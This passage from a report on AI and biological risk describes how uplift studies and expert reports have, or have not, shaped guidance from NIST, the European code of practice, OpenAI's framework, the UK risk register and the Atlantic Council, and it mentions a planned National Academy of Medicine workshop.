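### Where the studies have reached policy

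These findings came too late to have much influence on the main guidance documents. NIST published its second draft before o3 matched the virologists, and the European code of practice came out before the trial's results. The guidance did have some influence on the research, since Righetti used NIST's criteria to sort his threat scenarios.

He also showed how officials and companies could apply his estimates. He concluded that his AI scenario would count as severe harm under OpenAI's safety framework, which defines it as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He also placed the scenario on the kind of chart that the British government uses in its National Risk Register. These are his suggestions, which neither OpenAI nor the government has to accept.

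Policy writers don't always make their evidence easy to trace. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) tells American policymakers that language models can now give meaningful technical guidance throughout the engineering of a pathogen. It refers to controlled trials of uplift without naming them, so readers can't tell whether they include Hong and colleagues' trial, which had a null main result.

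Officials who read only one expert report could write quite different guidance depending on which question its experts set out to answer. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) compares the National Academies' study of biological design tools with a RAND report warning that language models were rapidly approaching expert level in biology. The Academies' framing favours continued monitoring, while RAND's may call for earlier prevention. Both reports can be right, since they describe different systems.

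In August 2026 the National Academy of Medicine (2026) planned a two-day, CEPI-supported workshop on where experts agree and disagree about these risks over the coming decade. It asked participants to consider how governance could adapt as AI changes and how to avoid frameworks that quickly become outdated.
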